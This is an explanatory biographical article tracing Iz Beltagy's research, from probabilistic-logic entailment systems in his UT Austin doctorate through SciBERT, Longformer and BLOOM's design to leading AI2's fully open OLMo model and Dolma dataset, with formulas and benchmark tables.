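# Iz Beltagy: from a doctorate in natural language semantics to leading research on OLMo

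## Doctoral research at UT Austin: combining logic with word statistics

Iz Beltagy researches natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2016. In 2017 he joined the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit in Seattle, where he later became research lead of OLMo, the institute's family of openly released language models. He also co-founded Spiffy, a shopping-software company now called Envive, and is its chief scientist. Until 2016 he published as Islam Beltagy or I. Beltagy, and the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, lists seven papers from 2013 to 2016 under *Islam Beltagy*.

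A language model is a program trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, summarise or write. It reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training begins with pretraining, the most expensive stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Developers differ in how much they release afterwards. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data and code may stay private. A fully open model comes with its parameters, its training data, the code for training and evaluation, and intermediate versions saved during training, so that outsiders can check what the model learned from and repeat the work. These ideas are central to Beltagy's later career, but his doctoral research began in formal logic.

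His thesis, *Natural Language Semantics Using Probabilistic Logic*, is dated December 2016 in *Combining Logical and Distributional Semantics*, a publication list from the University of Texas at Austin's machine learning group. The computer scientist Raymond Mooney and the linguist Katrin Erk supervised it. It addressed how a computer should represent the meaning of a sentence. First-order logic handles "no", "every" and "some" precisely and has standard methods of inference. But it treats statements as either true or false, with no degrees in between, and a theorem prover can't relate "car" to "vehicle" until somebody writes a rule connecting them.

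Distributional semantics has the opposite strengths. It represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word occurs in large collections of text. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "hamster" and "gerbil", get similar vectors, and the similarity comes in degrees. But the method handles sentence structure poorly. Simply adding up the word vectors gives the same result for "a man is walking and a woman is driving" as for "a man is driving and a woman is walking".

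Mike Lewis and Mark Steedman had also combined logic with word statistics. They used the statistics to distinguish word senses, then reasoned in standard logic without probabilities. Beltagy, Cheng and colleagues disagreed with that choice in *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015). They held that language and knowledge of the world are uncertain throughout, and that every step of inference should carry that uncertainty forward.

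### From sentences to probabilities

Garrette, Erk and Mooney took the first steps towards this framework in 2011, in *Integrating Logical Representations with Probabilistic Information using Markov Logic*, with a small set of short handmade sentences. In *Montague Meets Markov* (2013), Beltagy, Cuong Chau, Gemma Boleda, Dan Garrette and both supervisors extended the method from single words to phrases and ran it on public test sets.

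The main task was textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the text). The hypothesis follows if a human reader would judge it plausible given the text, a looser standard than strict proof. The system worked in three steps.

First, a program called Boxer parsed each sentence and turned it into a logical formula. "A man is driving a car" became

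$$\exists x,y,z.\; man(x) \land agent(y,x) \land drive(y) \land patient(y,z) \land car(z)$$

In words: there is a man x, a driving event y that x carries out, and a car z that undergoes it.

Next, the system compared words and phrases in the text with those in the hypothesis and generated a rule for each pair. If the hypothesis was "A guy is driving a vehicle", the useful rules were "every man is a guy" and "every car is a vehicle". The system computed each rule's weight from the similarity of the two vectors.

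The last step was inference, for which the group used a Markov logic network, a set of weighted logical rules that together define a probability for every possible state of affairs, or "world". The probability of a world x is

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, n_i(x)\Big)$$

Here w_i is the weight of rule i, n_i(x) is the number of instances of that rule that hold in world x, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add to one. A world that breaks a rule becomes less likely, but it is impossible only if the rule's weight is infinite.

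Take a single object C, the fact car(C), and the single rule "every car is a vehicle" with weight w. Only two worlds are left. If C is a vehicle, the rule holds once and the world scores e^w. If C is not a vehicle, the rule fails and the world scores e^0, which is 1. So

$$P(vehicle(C)) = \frac{e^w}{1+e^w}$$

At w = 2 this is about 0.88, and at w = 0 it is exactly 0.5. Inverting the formula converts a similarity score s into a weight w = log(s/(1−s)). A score of 0.88 gives a weight of about 2, and inference then returns 0.88. In the 2013 paper, Beltagy and colleagues used this conversion with one correction, related to the value of 0.5 at w = 0.

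### The trouble with one half

In Markov logic, a simple statement that no rule or fact bears on has a probability of 0.5, because the worlds where it is true and the worlds where it is false have equal total weight. This is a serious problem for entailment, because a hypothesis can get a high probability without any support from the text. If a text mentions four things and gives no evidence about ogres, the probability that at least one of them is an ogre is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94, and it rises as the text mentions more things.

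The remedy was a closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false, or very improbable, unless the text and the rules support it. In 2013 the group gave every simple statement a weight of −3, which lowers its default probability from 0.5 to about 0.05, and added 3 to each rule's weight to compensate.

That solution created another problem, because under a closed world every denial is true by default. In *On the Proper Treatment of Quantifiers in Probabilistic Logic Semantics*, Beltagy and Erk (2015) gave the example that "The sky is blue" would entail "No girl is dancing", because the text doesn't mention a dancing girl. They fixed this by adding a counter-rule, with a weight of 1.5, that a girl is dancing. This makes the denial improbable by default, so "The sky is blue" no longer entails it. A text that does rule out dancing still entails it, because the text has infinite weight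 in the calculation and overrides the counter-rule.

Words like "every" needed separate treatment because Markov logic also assumes that only the objects named in the formulas exist. Given only "Tweety is a bird that flies", the system would conclude that all birds fly, because Tweety would be the only bird. Beltagy and Erk therefore added a bird not mentioned in the text and checked whether the system concluded that this bird flies. The system does if the text is "All birds fly", but not if the text is only about Tweety. They admitted that this method would fail on a text such as "if there are exactly two birds, then all birds are black", but expected such sentences to be very rare.

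With these changes, the system got every answer right on two tests. The first was 1,024 machine-generated pairs of two-quantifier sentences, which covered the combinations of "some", "all", "no" and "not all". The second was the relevant part of FraCaS, a set of entailment problems devised by linguists, with words such as "few" and "most" left out. The perfect scores show that the encoding is correct, but they are weak evidence of how well the system handles ordinary prose, where parsing errors and missing word knowledge cause most of the wrong answers.

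### Early results and slow inference

The 2013 system, which predates these repairs, simply replaced "every" with "some", which changed about 5% of the sentences. It reached an accuracy of 0.57 on RTE-1, a test of 800 sentence pairs of which half are entailments. That was higher than the 0.52 scored by a purely logical system by Johan Bos and Katja Markert and the 0.49 to 0.51 scored by methods based on word vectors alone, but lower than the 0.59 scored by the best entry in the original competition. All of these scores are close to the 0.50 expected from guessing.

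Beltagy and colleagues also tested their system on sentence similarity. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5, and researchers measure how well a system's scores correlate with those ratings (1 is perfect agreement). On short video descriptions, the full logical system reached 0.66. The correlation rose to 0.73 when they dropped the information about who did what to whom, and a method that only added word vectors together reached 0.78. They blamed parsing errors and a test that put little weight on sentence structure. But adding the logic to an ensemble of vector methods raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.85, so it contributed something the vectors lacked.

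Speed was the larger obstacle. On RTE-1 the software ran out of memory on 118 of the 800 pairs, and the group had to count those as "not entailed". Before a Markov logic program can compute anything, it has to write out every instance of every formula, substituting each known object for each variable. Sentences of ordinary length produce formulas with many variables. With c objects and v variables, a formula has c^v instances, so ten objects and six variables produce a million.

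One way out was to switch to a logic in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1, as Beltagy, Erk and Mooney did in *Probabilistic Soft Logic for Semantic Textual Similarity* (2014). Finding the most probable set of truth values then becomes a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The standard version of this logic treats "and" too strictly for judging similarity. "A man is driving" gives no support to "A man is driving a car", because the car is missing. The paper instead averages the truth values of the parts. Three of the five parts of the second sentence's logical formula hold, which gives 0.6.

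They compared the systems on video descriptions, longer news sentences, and SICK, a collection of about 10,000 simple sentence pairs built to test how meanings combine. The figures are correlations with human ratings.

| System | Video descriptions | News sentences | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding word vectors | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Markov logic | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Soft logic without word-similarity rules | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
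| Soft logic with word-similarity rules | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Best system of the 2012 competition | 0.87 | 0.68 | not tested |

Soft logic took an average of 8 seconds per pair on the video descriptions, compared with a minute and a half for Markov logic. On the news sentences, Markov logic hit its ten-minute limit on 1,457 of 1,500 pairs and fell back on a cruder method, so its low score there is due more to the time limit than to the theory. The word-similarity rules added little on SICK, where paired sentences already share most of their words.

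For entailment, the group kept Markov logic and made it faster. Existing software could compute the probability only of a simple statement, and the usual workaround for a whole sentence expanded it into an enormous list of alternatives. In *Efficient Markov Logic Inference for Natural Language Semantics* (2014), Beltagy and Mooney computed the sentence's probability directly, as the constant Z with the sentence added as a fixed requirement, divided by Z without it. They estimated both values with a sampling method called SampleSearch. They also modified the closed-world assumption so that a statement was false, rather than merely improbable, if neither the text nor the rules could lead to it. The program can then discard almost every instance of the formula before it starts. On SICK, Beltagy and colleagues later counted an average of six remaining instances per hypothesis, instead of millions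 or even billions. With a limit of two minutes per run, about 1% of the pairs still timed out.

### The SICK results

Beltagy, Stephen Roller, Boleda, Erk and Mooney entered the system in SemEval-2014, an annual competition in language analysis that used SICK that year. Half of the task was to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neither. *UTexas* (Beltagy, Roller et al., 2014) reported 73.2% accuracy, below the median of 77.1% for all teams. A baseline with no logic, which used vector similarity and counted 13 keywords such as "no" and "some", scored 70.0%. On the other half of the task, rating similarity, the baseline beat soft logic, 0.711 to 0.689. The team pointed out that most contradictions in SICK are two near-identical sentences with a negation in one of them, so a program can catch many of them by spotting a word such as "no".

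They traced most of the errors to missing or underweighted word rules, and the fullest version of the system was designed to supply them. *Representing Meaning*, published in *Computational Linguistics* in December 2016 with Roller and Pengxiang Cheng among its authors, describes how to find the rules a pair needs. The program removes what the two formulas share and makes a rule from what remains. For example, it extracts "every ogre is a monster" from "An ogre loves a princess" and "A monster loves a princess". A trained classifier then evaluates the rule using word vectors and WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of relations between words.

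This system scored 85.1% on SICK, compared with 84.6% for the previous best system, by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier. The difference is about 25 of the 4,927 sentence pairs, and it depended on a component that memorised the entailment rules seen in training. Without that component, the system scored 84.3%.

The logic alone reached an accuracy of 63.5%. Handling negation under the closed-world assumption raised this to 71.7%, because the system could now tell a contradiction from an unrelated sentence. Working out when both sentences refer to the same person or event raised it to 73.4%, and adding the classifier's rules raised it to 83.0%. When Beltagy and colleagues replaced the classifier's verdicts with human ones, accuracy reached 95.5%. On sentences this simple, the logic was nearly good enough, and the system was held back by its limited knowledge of words.

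The thesis added a third task, answering questions on open-ended subjects. Beltagy and Chris Quirk of Microsoft Research also published *Improved Semantic Parsers For If-Then Statements* (2016), a paper on turning users' commands to digital assistants into executable rules. Quirk, Mooney and Galley (2015) had already worked on this problem in *Language to Code*, where they trained a program to translate descriptions of simple "if-then" recipes into code. Beltagy and Quirk improved on such parsers with both conventional methods and neural networks, and generated extra training examples by paraphrasing.

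Neural networks soon displaced the logical approach to entailment as well. Google released BERT in 2018, the year after Beltagy moved to AI2. BERT learned about words in pretraining and needed only some further training on labelled sentence pairs, without a parser or rules, to outperform logic-based systems.

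## Experiments on pretraining at AI2 and BigScience, 2017–2022

After his doctorate, Beltagy moved from logic to neural networks. Envive's *Iz Beltagy*, a company biography, describes him as an early machine-learning engineer at Quora, the question-and-answer website, but gives no dates for the job. By his own account, he became a senior research scientist at AI2 in January 2021 and moved to AllenNLP, the institute's general language-processing team, that May.

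Beltagy's early work at AI2 was closely tied to Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for scientific papers. His publications listed on IIT Gandhinagar's *Iz Beltagy* page include a paper on the engine's database and a software toolkit for biomedical text. He wrote many of his papers from these years with Kyle Lo, Arman Cohan and Matthew Peters. Lo worked on the Semantic Scholar team and, according to NISO's *Kyle Lo* page, helped create several public collections of scientific text. Cohan studied citations and the summarising of long papers. Peters joined AI2 in 2016, a year before Beltagy, according to GeekWire. He had worked at the software company Moz and was first author on ELMo, a pretrained language model that preceded BERT. He later co-founded Spiffy with Beltagy.

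### Which text to pretrain on

BERT is a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, in which each token draws information from other tokens through attention. In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in tokens that have been hidden in a text. Researchers then fine-tune the model by training it a little further on labelled examples of one task. In science, those examples are expensive because only experts can label them. BERT had also learned from general text such as Wikipedia.

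In *SciBERT* (2019), Beltagy, Lo and Cohan tested whether pretraining on scientific papers would help. They kept BERT's design and size but trained on the full text of 1.14 million papers from Semantic Scholar, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science. The papers contained 3.17 billion tokens, close to BERT's 3.3 billion, so the amount of text can't explain a difference in results. They also built a new vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens from the papers, only 42% of which overlapped with BERT's.

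They fine-tuned both models on eleven tests, such as finding the names of diseases or classifying why one paper cites another. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, on a scale up to 100. SciBERT averaged 79.3 and BERT 77.2. The largest gain was in classifying the reasons for citations, from BERT's 63.9 to SciBERT's 71.0. Scores for sorting paper titles into seven fields of study improved only from 65.4 to 65.7.

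The new vocabulary accounted for about 0.6 points on average, so Beltagy and colleagues credited most of the gain to the scientific text. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the version with BERT's old vocabulary started from BERT's trained parameters and the other was trained from scratch. They also compared SciBERT with published scores for BioBERT, a version of BERT trained further on 18 billion tokens of biomedical text. On identifying relations between chemicals and proteins, SciBERT scored 83.6 and BioBERT 76.7. But ordinary BERT scored 79.1 in their setup, so some of SciBERT's lead probably comes from how they fine-tuned the models.

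SciBERT took a week to train from scratch. Continuing to pretrain a finished general model on specialised text required less computation, but larger general models might have made specialisation unnecessary. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan, Marasović and five colleagues, including Lo and Beltagy, tested whether it still helped RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on 160 gigabytes of varied text. They used two classification tasks in each of four fields: biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. For each task, they compared plain RoBERTa with versions pretrained further on a large collection of texts from the field, on the task's own training texts without their labels, or on both in turn. As a control, they also continued pretraining on text from an unrelated field.

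| Task | RoBERTa | Field's text | Task's text | Both | Unrelated field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Sentence roles in medical abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Reasons for citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science abstracts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
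| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
| Helpfulness of reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

All the figures are F1 scores averaged over five runs. Training on text from the right field helped on seven tasks and made no difference on news topics, which RoBERTa's original training text already covered well. Training on unrelated text lowered the score on five tasks, so the benefit doesn't come simply from more training. The two most striking results come from the smallest test sets, with 139 examples for citations and 65 for partisan news. On partisan news, the scores varied from run to run by more than the gain.

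Pretraining on a task's own text was much faster than pretraining on text from the whole field, about 60 times faster for one medical task. But each model gained only on the task whose text it was trained on, and did worse on the other task in the same field. Gururangan and colleagues also tried selecting sentences from the field that resembled the task's text. With 500 of these for each task sentence, the score on the citation task reached 75.5, about the same as with pretraining on the full collection. The paper was runner-up for best paper at ACL 2020, a leading conference in natural language processing.

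SciBERT remained in use long after larger models appeared. *Encoder Fine-tuning with Stochastic Sampling Outperforms Open-weight GPT in Astronomy Knowledge Extraction* (2025) describes a system built on SciBERT, which was chosen for its pretraining on scientific text.

### Attention over long documents

SciBERT and RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at a time, and the average paper in SciBERT's training collection has 2,769. The limit comes from the cost of attention. For each token, a transformer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every token's key to get a score for each pair, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. For a whole text this is

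$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V hold the vectors of all the tokens and d_k is the length of a key. The product QK^T contains a score for every pair, so n tokens need n² scores. A text twice as long needs four times as many.

Researchers had been truncating long documents or splitting them into pieces, then combining the pieces with code written for each task. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) instead limited each token's attention to a window of 512 tokens, 256 on either side. With full attention, a text of 4,096 tokens has 4,096 × 4,096 pairs, or about 16.8 million. With the window it has 4,096 × 512, or about 2.1 million, an eighth as many. Splitting the text into eight separate blocks would give the same number of pairs, but no information could pass between blocks. Because the windows overlap, information can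 travel another 256 tokens in each direction with every layer of the network.

The window alone isn't enough for tasks such as question answering, where the model has to compare every part of a document with the question. Longformer therefore gives a few chosen tokens global attention, so they attend to the whole text and every token attends to them. For question answering, these are the tokens in the question. For classification, a special token represents the whole document. A question of 20 tokens adds about 160,000 pairs, or 8%. The researcher has to choose the global tokens for each task, but this is much simpler than designing a new system to combine pieces of text.

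*Don't Stop Pretraining* appeared in the same month. The Longformer group also saved money by continuing from an existing model. They started from RoBERTa, whose parameters include a vector for each of its 512 positions, and copied those vectors eight times to cover 4,096 positions. Before any further training, the model was nearly as accurate as RoBERTa at filling in hidden tokens, and after 2,000 training steps it was more accurate.

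In the main comparison, a version of RoBERTa processed each document in pieces and combined the results.

| Task | RoBERTa in pieces | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| WikiHop (questions that need several documents) | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need two paragraphs) | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| OntoNotes (which words refer to the same thing) | 78.4 | 78.6 |
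| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 95.3 | 95.7 |
| Partisan news | 87.4 | 94.8 |

The gains are small where documents are short or the evidence lies close together. The gain on partisan news is large, but it amounts to only a handful of articles, because the dataset has 645 articles and only a tenth of them are in the evaluation set. WikiHop provides better evidence, because Beltagy and colleagues removed parts of the model there to test which ones mattered. In a shorter training run, Longformer scored 73.8. Without global attention and its separate parameters, the score fell to 65.5. When they restricted the model to 512 tokens with full attention, it scored 71.7, slightly below RoBERTa, so the improvement came from the longer input rather than the extra pretraining.

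They later added a version that writes text, the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder, and tested it by having it summarise long scientific papers from a collection that Cohan and others had assembled in 2018. Its summaries scored 44.4 for word overlap with the papers' abstracts when it read 4,096 tokens, and 46.6 when it read 16,384. The higher score equalled that of Google's BigBird, a similar model that read 4,096 tokens but started from a model pretrained for summarising.

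OpenAI's Sparse Transformer had used a window similar to Longformer's in 2019 to model text, images and audio, and Google's ETC combined windows with global tokens soon after Longformer. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan contributed a version that researchers could fit into an existing pretrained model and fine-tune on ordinary tasks. The three kept working together. The ACL Anthology's *Iz Beltagy* page lists a 2021 tutorial on long texts that they gave with Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Sewon Min, and a 2024 paper on generating text by diffusion, a method better known from image generators.

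A limit of 4,096 tokens is now very small, and leading models accept hundreds of thousands or more. Better software and hardware have made full attention practical at lengths that were impractical in 2020. But Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, both open-weight models from 2025, still use sliding windows, alternating sliding-window layers with full-attention layers.

### Choosing a design for BLOOM

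By 2021 the most capable language models were far larger than RoBERTa, and very few organisations could afford to train one. BigScience was an open collaboration to build such a model in public. The company Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing founded it with a grant of time on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and formed 30 working groups (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). Beltagy chaired the architecture and scaling group with Julien Launay of the company LightOn. The group had to decide what kind of model to train and how large to make it, with only one attempt at full size.

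The models in Beltagy's earlier experiments needed fine-tuning for each task. This is impractical for models with more than 100 billion parameters, so the group judged designs by zero-shot performance, or how well a model does a task from written instructions without any examples. They left out encoder-only models such as BERT because these produce only as many tokens as they take in and are poorly suited to zero-shot use.

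*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which Beltagy co-authored, compared three designs. In a causal decoder, the design of the GPT models, each token attends only to earlier tokens. In an encoder-decoder, one half of the network processes the input, with all input tokens attending to one another, and the other half writes the output. A non-causal decoder is a single network in which input tokens attend to one another but output tokens attend only to earlier tokens. The group combined these designs with different training objectives, either predicting the next token or filling in hidden stretches of text. They trained six models on 168 billion tokens each. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, sizes that required about the same amount of computation.

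Immediately after pretraining, the causal decoder had the highest average accuracy on one set of 31 tests, at 44.2%. The non-causal decoder scored 43.5% and the encoder-decoder 39.9%, compared with 32.9% for guessing. All three were close to chance on a second set of tests, so this ranking depends on the first set. Wang and colleagues found that much of the causal decoder's advantage came from one test, which involved predicting the last word of a passage.

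When they fine-tuned the models on a large mixture of tasks written as instructions and then tested them on new tasks, the order reversed, and the encoder-decoder trained to fill in hidden text came first. They proposed a compromise that would produce both kinds of model for about 1.3 times the compute needed for one. A developer would train a causal decoder, keep one copy for generating text, and continue pretraining another as a non-causal decoder that fills in gaps. The architectural change adds no parameters and only affects which tokens can attend to which.

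BLOOM became a causal decoder. The remaining choices came from *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a study that Beltagy and Launay supervised jointly. The team tested one change at a time on models with 1.3 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on 27 tasks.

One test compared ways of encoding each token's position. ALiBi, which weakens attention steadily as the distance between two tokens grows, scored 43.7%, compared with 41.7% for learned position vectors and 41.5% for rotary embeddings, which encode relative distance by rotating the query and key vectors. BLOOM used ALiBi. Training on the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, papers and code, gave 42.8%, about a point more than training on web text from the OSCAR collection. Training on 13 languages instead of English alone lowered scores on English tests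 by about three points, but the project accepted that loss because BLOOM was meant to serve many languages.

The study also explains why BLOOM didn't use Longformer's kind of attention. With L layers, vectors of length d and a text of n tokens, the computation per token is roughly

$$C = 2\,(12Ld^2 + Lnd)$$

Only the second term depends on the length of the text, and a sliding window reduces that term. In BLOOM, which has a width of d = 14,336 and reads 2,048 tokens at a time, the second term is about 1% of the total, so a window would save almost nothing. It would be about 31% in a model with the smaller Longformer's width of 768 and full attention over 4,096 tokens, so windows save much more in small models that read long texts.

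The team based the model's size on the computing time available, which was 384 GPUs for 18 weeks, or about 1.16 million GPU-hours. They converted this into a cautious budget of 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the budget allowed 162 billion parameters with 400 billion tokens, or 185 billion with 350 billion tokens. Their own measurements favoured a larger model, with 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. But so little text would have included hardly any of the rarer languages, so they set a target of 300 to 400 billion tokens. After timing 20 possible shapes, they chose 176 billion parameters in 70 layers because it ran slightly faster than a deeper alternative.

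This part of the study was the first to become outdated, because in 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. For the compute available for BLOOM, their results implied a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Le Scao and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that BigScience didn't have a trillion tokens of good multilingual text, since its whole collection held about 341 billion. In response to the new findings, the project trained BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

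BLOOM departed from the results of the small experiments by including an extra normalisation step after the first layer. The step had lowered accuracy from 43.5% to 42.2% in those experiments, but the project used it because it had made training more stable in a trial with 104 billion parameters. That trial used a number format more prone to instability than the final run's, and the BLOOM paper acknowledges that the step may have been unnecessary. The paper also cautions that results from models with 1.3 billion parameters may not hold for a model more than a hundred times larger.

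Training BLOOM took three and a half months and ended in 2022. The BLOOM paper names Beltagy as a major contributor, which it defines as someone who was indispensable to the project or spent more than a fifth of their time on it. It also lists Lo among those who worked on the data. On English tests, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020 and less accurate than newer models.

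The causal decoder is still the standard design for large language models, but most open-weight models since Meta's first Llama in 2023 have used rotary embeddings instead of ALiBi, which BigScience chose. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. BigScience had ruled out that design for lack of suitable software.

BigScience published BLOOM's parameters and code, and the architecture group released its test models and the notes from its weekly meetings. The project could distribute only 223 of the 498 parts of the training data because of licences, privacy and agreements with the data's owners. Researchers had to apply for access to the rest.

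## Leading OLMo, a model released with its data and code

By early 2023, companies had stopped publishing details of their most capable language models. From January to March, by Beltagy's account, researchers at AI2 discussed whether the institute needed to train a large model of its own and whether it could. Beltagy, who had just faced the same questions with BLOOM, worked on the feasibility studies. In February, the operators of LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland, offered AI2 two million GPU-hours, an offer Beltagy credits to his colleague Dirk Groeneveld. BigScience had planned BLOOM for 1.16 million GPU-hours, though on different chips. Beltagy became the project's research lead in March.

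AI2 announced OLMo in May 2023 as a model "made by scientists, for scientists", with a target of 70 billion parameters. In June, the institute's podcast, NLP Highlights, introduced Beltagy and Groeneveld as the research and engineering leads in the episode *Building an open source LM, with Iz Beltagy and Dirk Groeneveld* (2023). AI2 published the training text, Dolma, in August, and the first models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, in February 2024.

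### Dolma

Developers of open-weight models often keep the training text private, which makes it hard to study how that text affects what a model can do. In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) gave this as the reason for building Dolma. They chose publicly available sources that other developers commonly used.

| Source | Type of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
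|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,180 |
| GitHub | code | 210 | 342 |
| Reddit | social media | 377 | 80 |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 38.8 | 57 |
| Project Gutenberg | books | 0.056 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia | encyclopedia | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 2,668 |

The Dolma paper's title gives the total as three trillion tokens because that figure comes from a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Scientific papers make up only 2% of the collection, but that is 18 times as much scientific text as Beltagy used for SciBERT.

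Most of the work went into cleaning the web pages. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues describe the steps in *Dolma* (2024), which lists Beltagy among its senior authors. The team first used a classifier to identify each page's language and kept the English pages. Simple rules then removed low-quality text, such as pages full of repetition and paragraphs that didn't end in punctuation. Other filters removed toxic passages and masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. If a page contained many of these addresses or numbers, the filters discarded the whole page.

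The team first removed duplicate pages with the same web address, then duplicate documents, then duplicate paragraphs. They used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the text already processed. It catches every repeat but occasionally flags new text as a repeat. Storing billions of paragraphs and comparing them exactly would need far more memory.

AI2 kept the sources separate in the released collection, so other researchers can mix them in different proportions. For OLMo, the team removed any document containing a paragraph from Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 585 domains. Otherwise the model could do well on Paloma because it had been trained on the test text.

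### Design and training

OLMo is a causal decoder, like BLOOM, but it reflects the later finding that developers had been training models on too little text. The 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, read 2.46 trillion tokens, or about 350 for each parameter. BLOOM read about two per parameter. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, OLMo-7B needed

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2.46\times10^{12}) \approx 1.0\times10^{23}$$

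operations, about a quarter of BLOOM's budget. The smaller model read 2 trillion tokens. Both models could take in 2,048 tokens at a time.

Most of the design followed Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM. The team used rotary embeddings for token positions, although another method, ALiBi, had done better in BigScience's tests. To make training more stable, they left out bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. They used the SwiGLU activation function, in which half of a layer's numbers control how much of the other half passes through.

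Their choice of normalisation was less common. A transformer regularly rescales the numbers passing between its layers to keep them from growing or shrinking out of control. For a vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ, OLMo computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

After layer normalization, most models multiply the result by learned values, and some also add learned values. OLMo does neither. Groeneveld and colleagues considered this the safest option, and it was also the fastest of those they tried.

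Groeneveld and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on AMD chips and once on Nvidia chips, to check that their code worked equally well on both. The AMD run used up to 1,024 GPUs on LUMI, whose staff also contributed expertise. The Nvidia run used 216 GPUs supplied by MosaicML. After 2 trillion tokens, the two models had nearly identical test scores. The runs used 239 megawatt-hours of electricity. The team estimated the emissions at 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide, all from the MosaicML run in Australia, because LUMI runs on hydroelectric power. They called this a lower bound because it leaves out debugging, trial runs and the manufacture of the hardware.

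During training, the team tested the model every 1,000 steps, or about every 4 billion tokens. They used the results to choose the architecture, the mixture of data and the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. The tests were multiple-choice questions, mostly on common sense and elementary science. The researchers calculated the probability the model gave each option, adjusted for the length of the options on some tests, and counted the most probable option as the model's answer. Because the model doesn't have to write an answer, even a half-trained one can do better than chance, so the scores were useful early on.

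The team also found that a short final phase of 1,000 training steps, during which they reduced the learning rate to zero, raised accuracy on seven of the nine tests they were then using.

### How OLMo compared with other models

The paper's first version ranked OLMo-7B second among seven models of similar size, just behind Falcon, but the final version ranked it fifth. Both rankings are based on average accuracy without examples in the prompt, across nine tests in the first version and eight in the final one.

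| Model | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.4 | 70.5 |
| Falcon | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| MPT | 71.5 | 69.8 |
| LLaMA | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| OLMo | 71.6 | 69.3 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 69.0 | 66.6 |
| Pythia | 65.4 | 63.0 |

OLMo's results on the eight shared tests didn't change. Its average fell because the team dropped the ninth test, an easy one where it had scored 90%. The two Llama models moved up because they score higher on the same tests in the final version, by 3 points for LLaMA and more than 4 for Llama 2. So OLMo's early lead over Llama 2 came from how the team had measured Llama 2. In the final version, only 1.2 points separate the top five models, too little to rank them with confidence. On these tests, OLMo had roughly caught up with the open-weight models of 2023 and was well ahead of Pythia, an earlier fully open model. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 60.4, a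 point above TinyLlama and six below the somewhat larger StableLM.

These tests did not reveal a serious weakness. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, OLMo-7B scored 28.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. AI2 worked to improve this score in an updated model in April 2024, mainly by changing the mixture of training text and the order in which it was used.

Because models split text into tokens differently, the team reported the text-prediction results on Paloma in bits per byte,

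$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\log_2 p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where B is the length of the text in bytes and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a program that considered all 256 possible bytes equally likely would score 8. OLMo-7B did better than every other model on C4, a collection of web text. It learned less efficiently than the others on Wikipedia and scientific papers, which is what one would expect from a training sample that was 89% web pages. Comparisons on Paloma probably understate OLMo's standing, since the other developers hadn't removed the test passages from their own training text.

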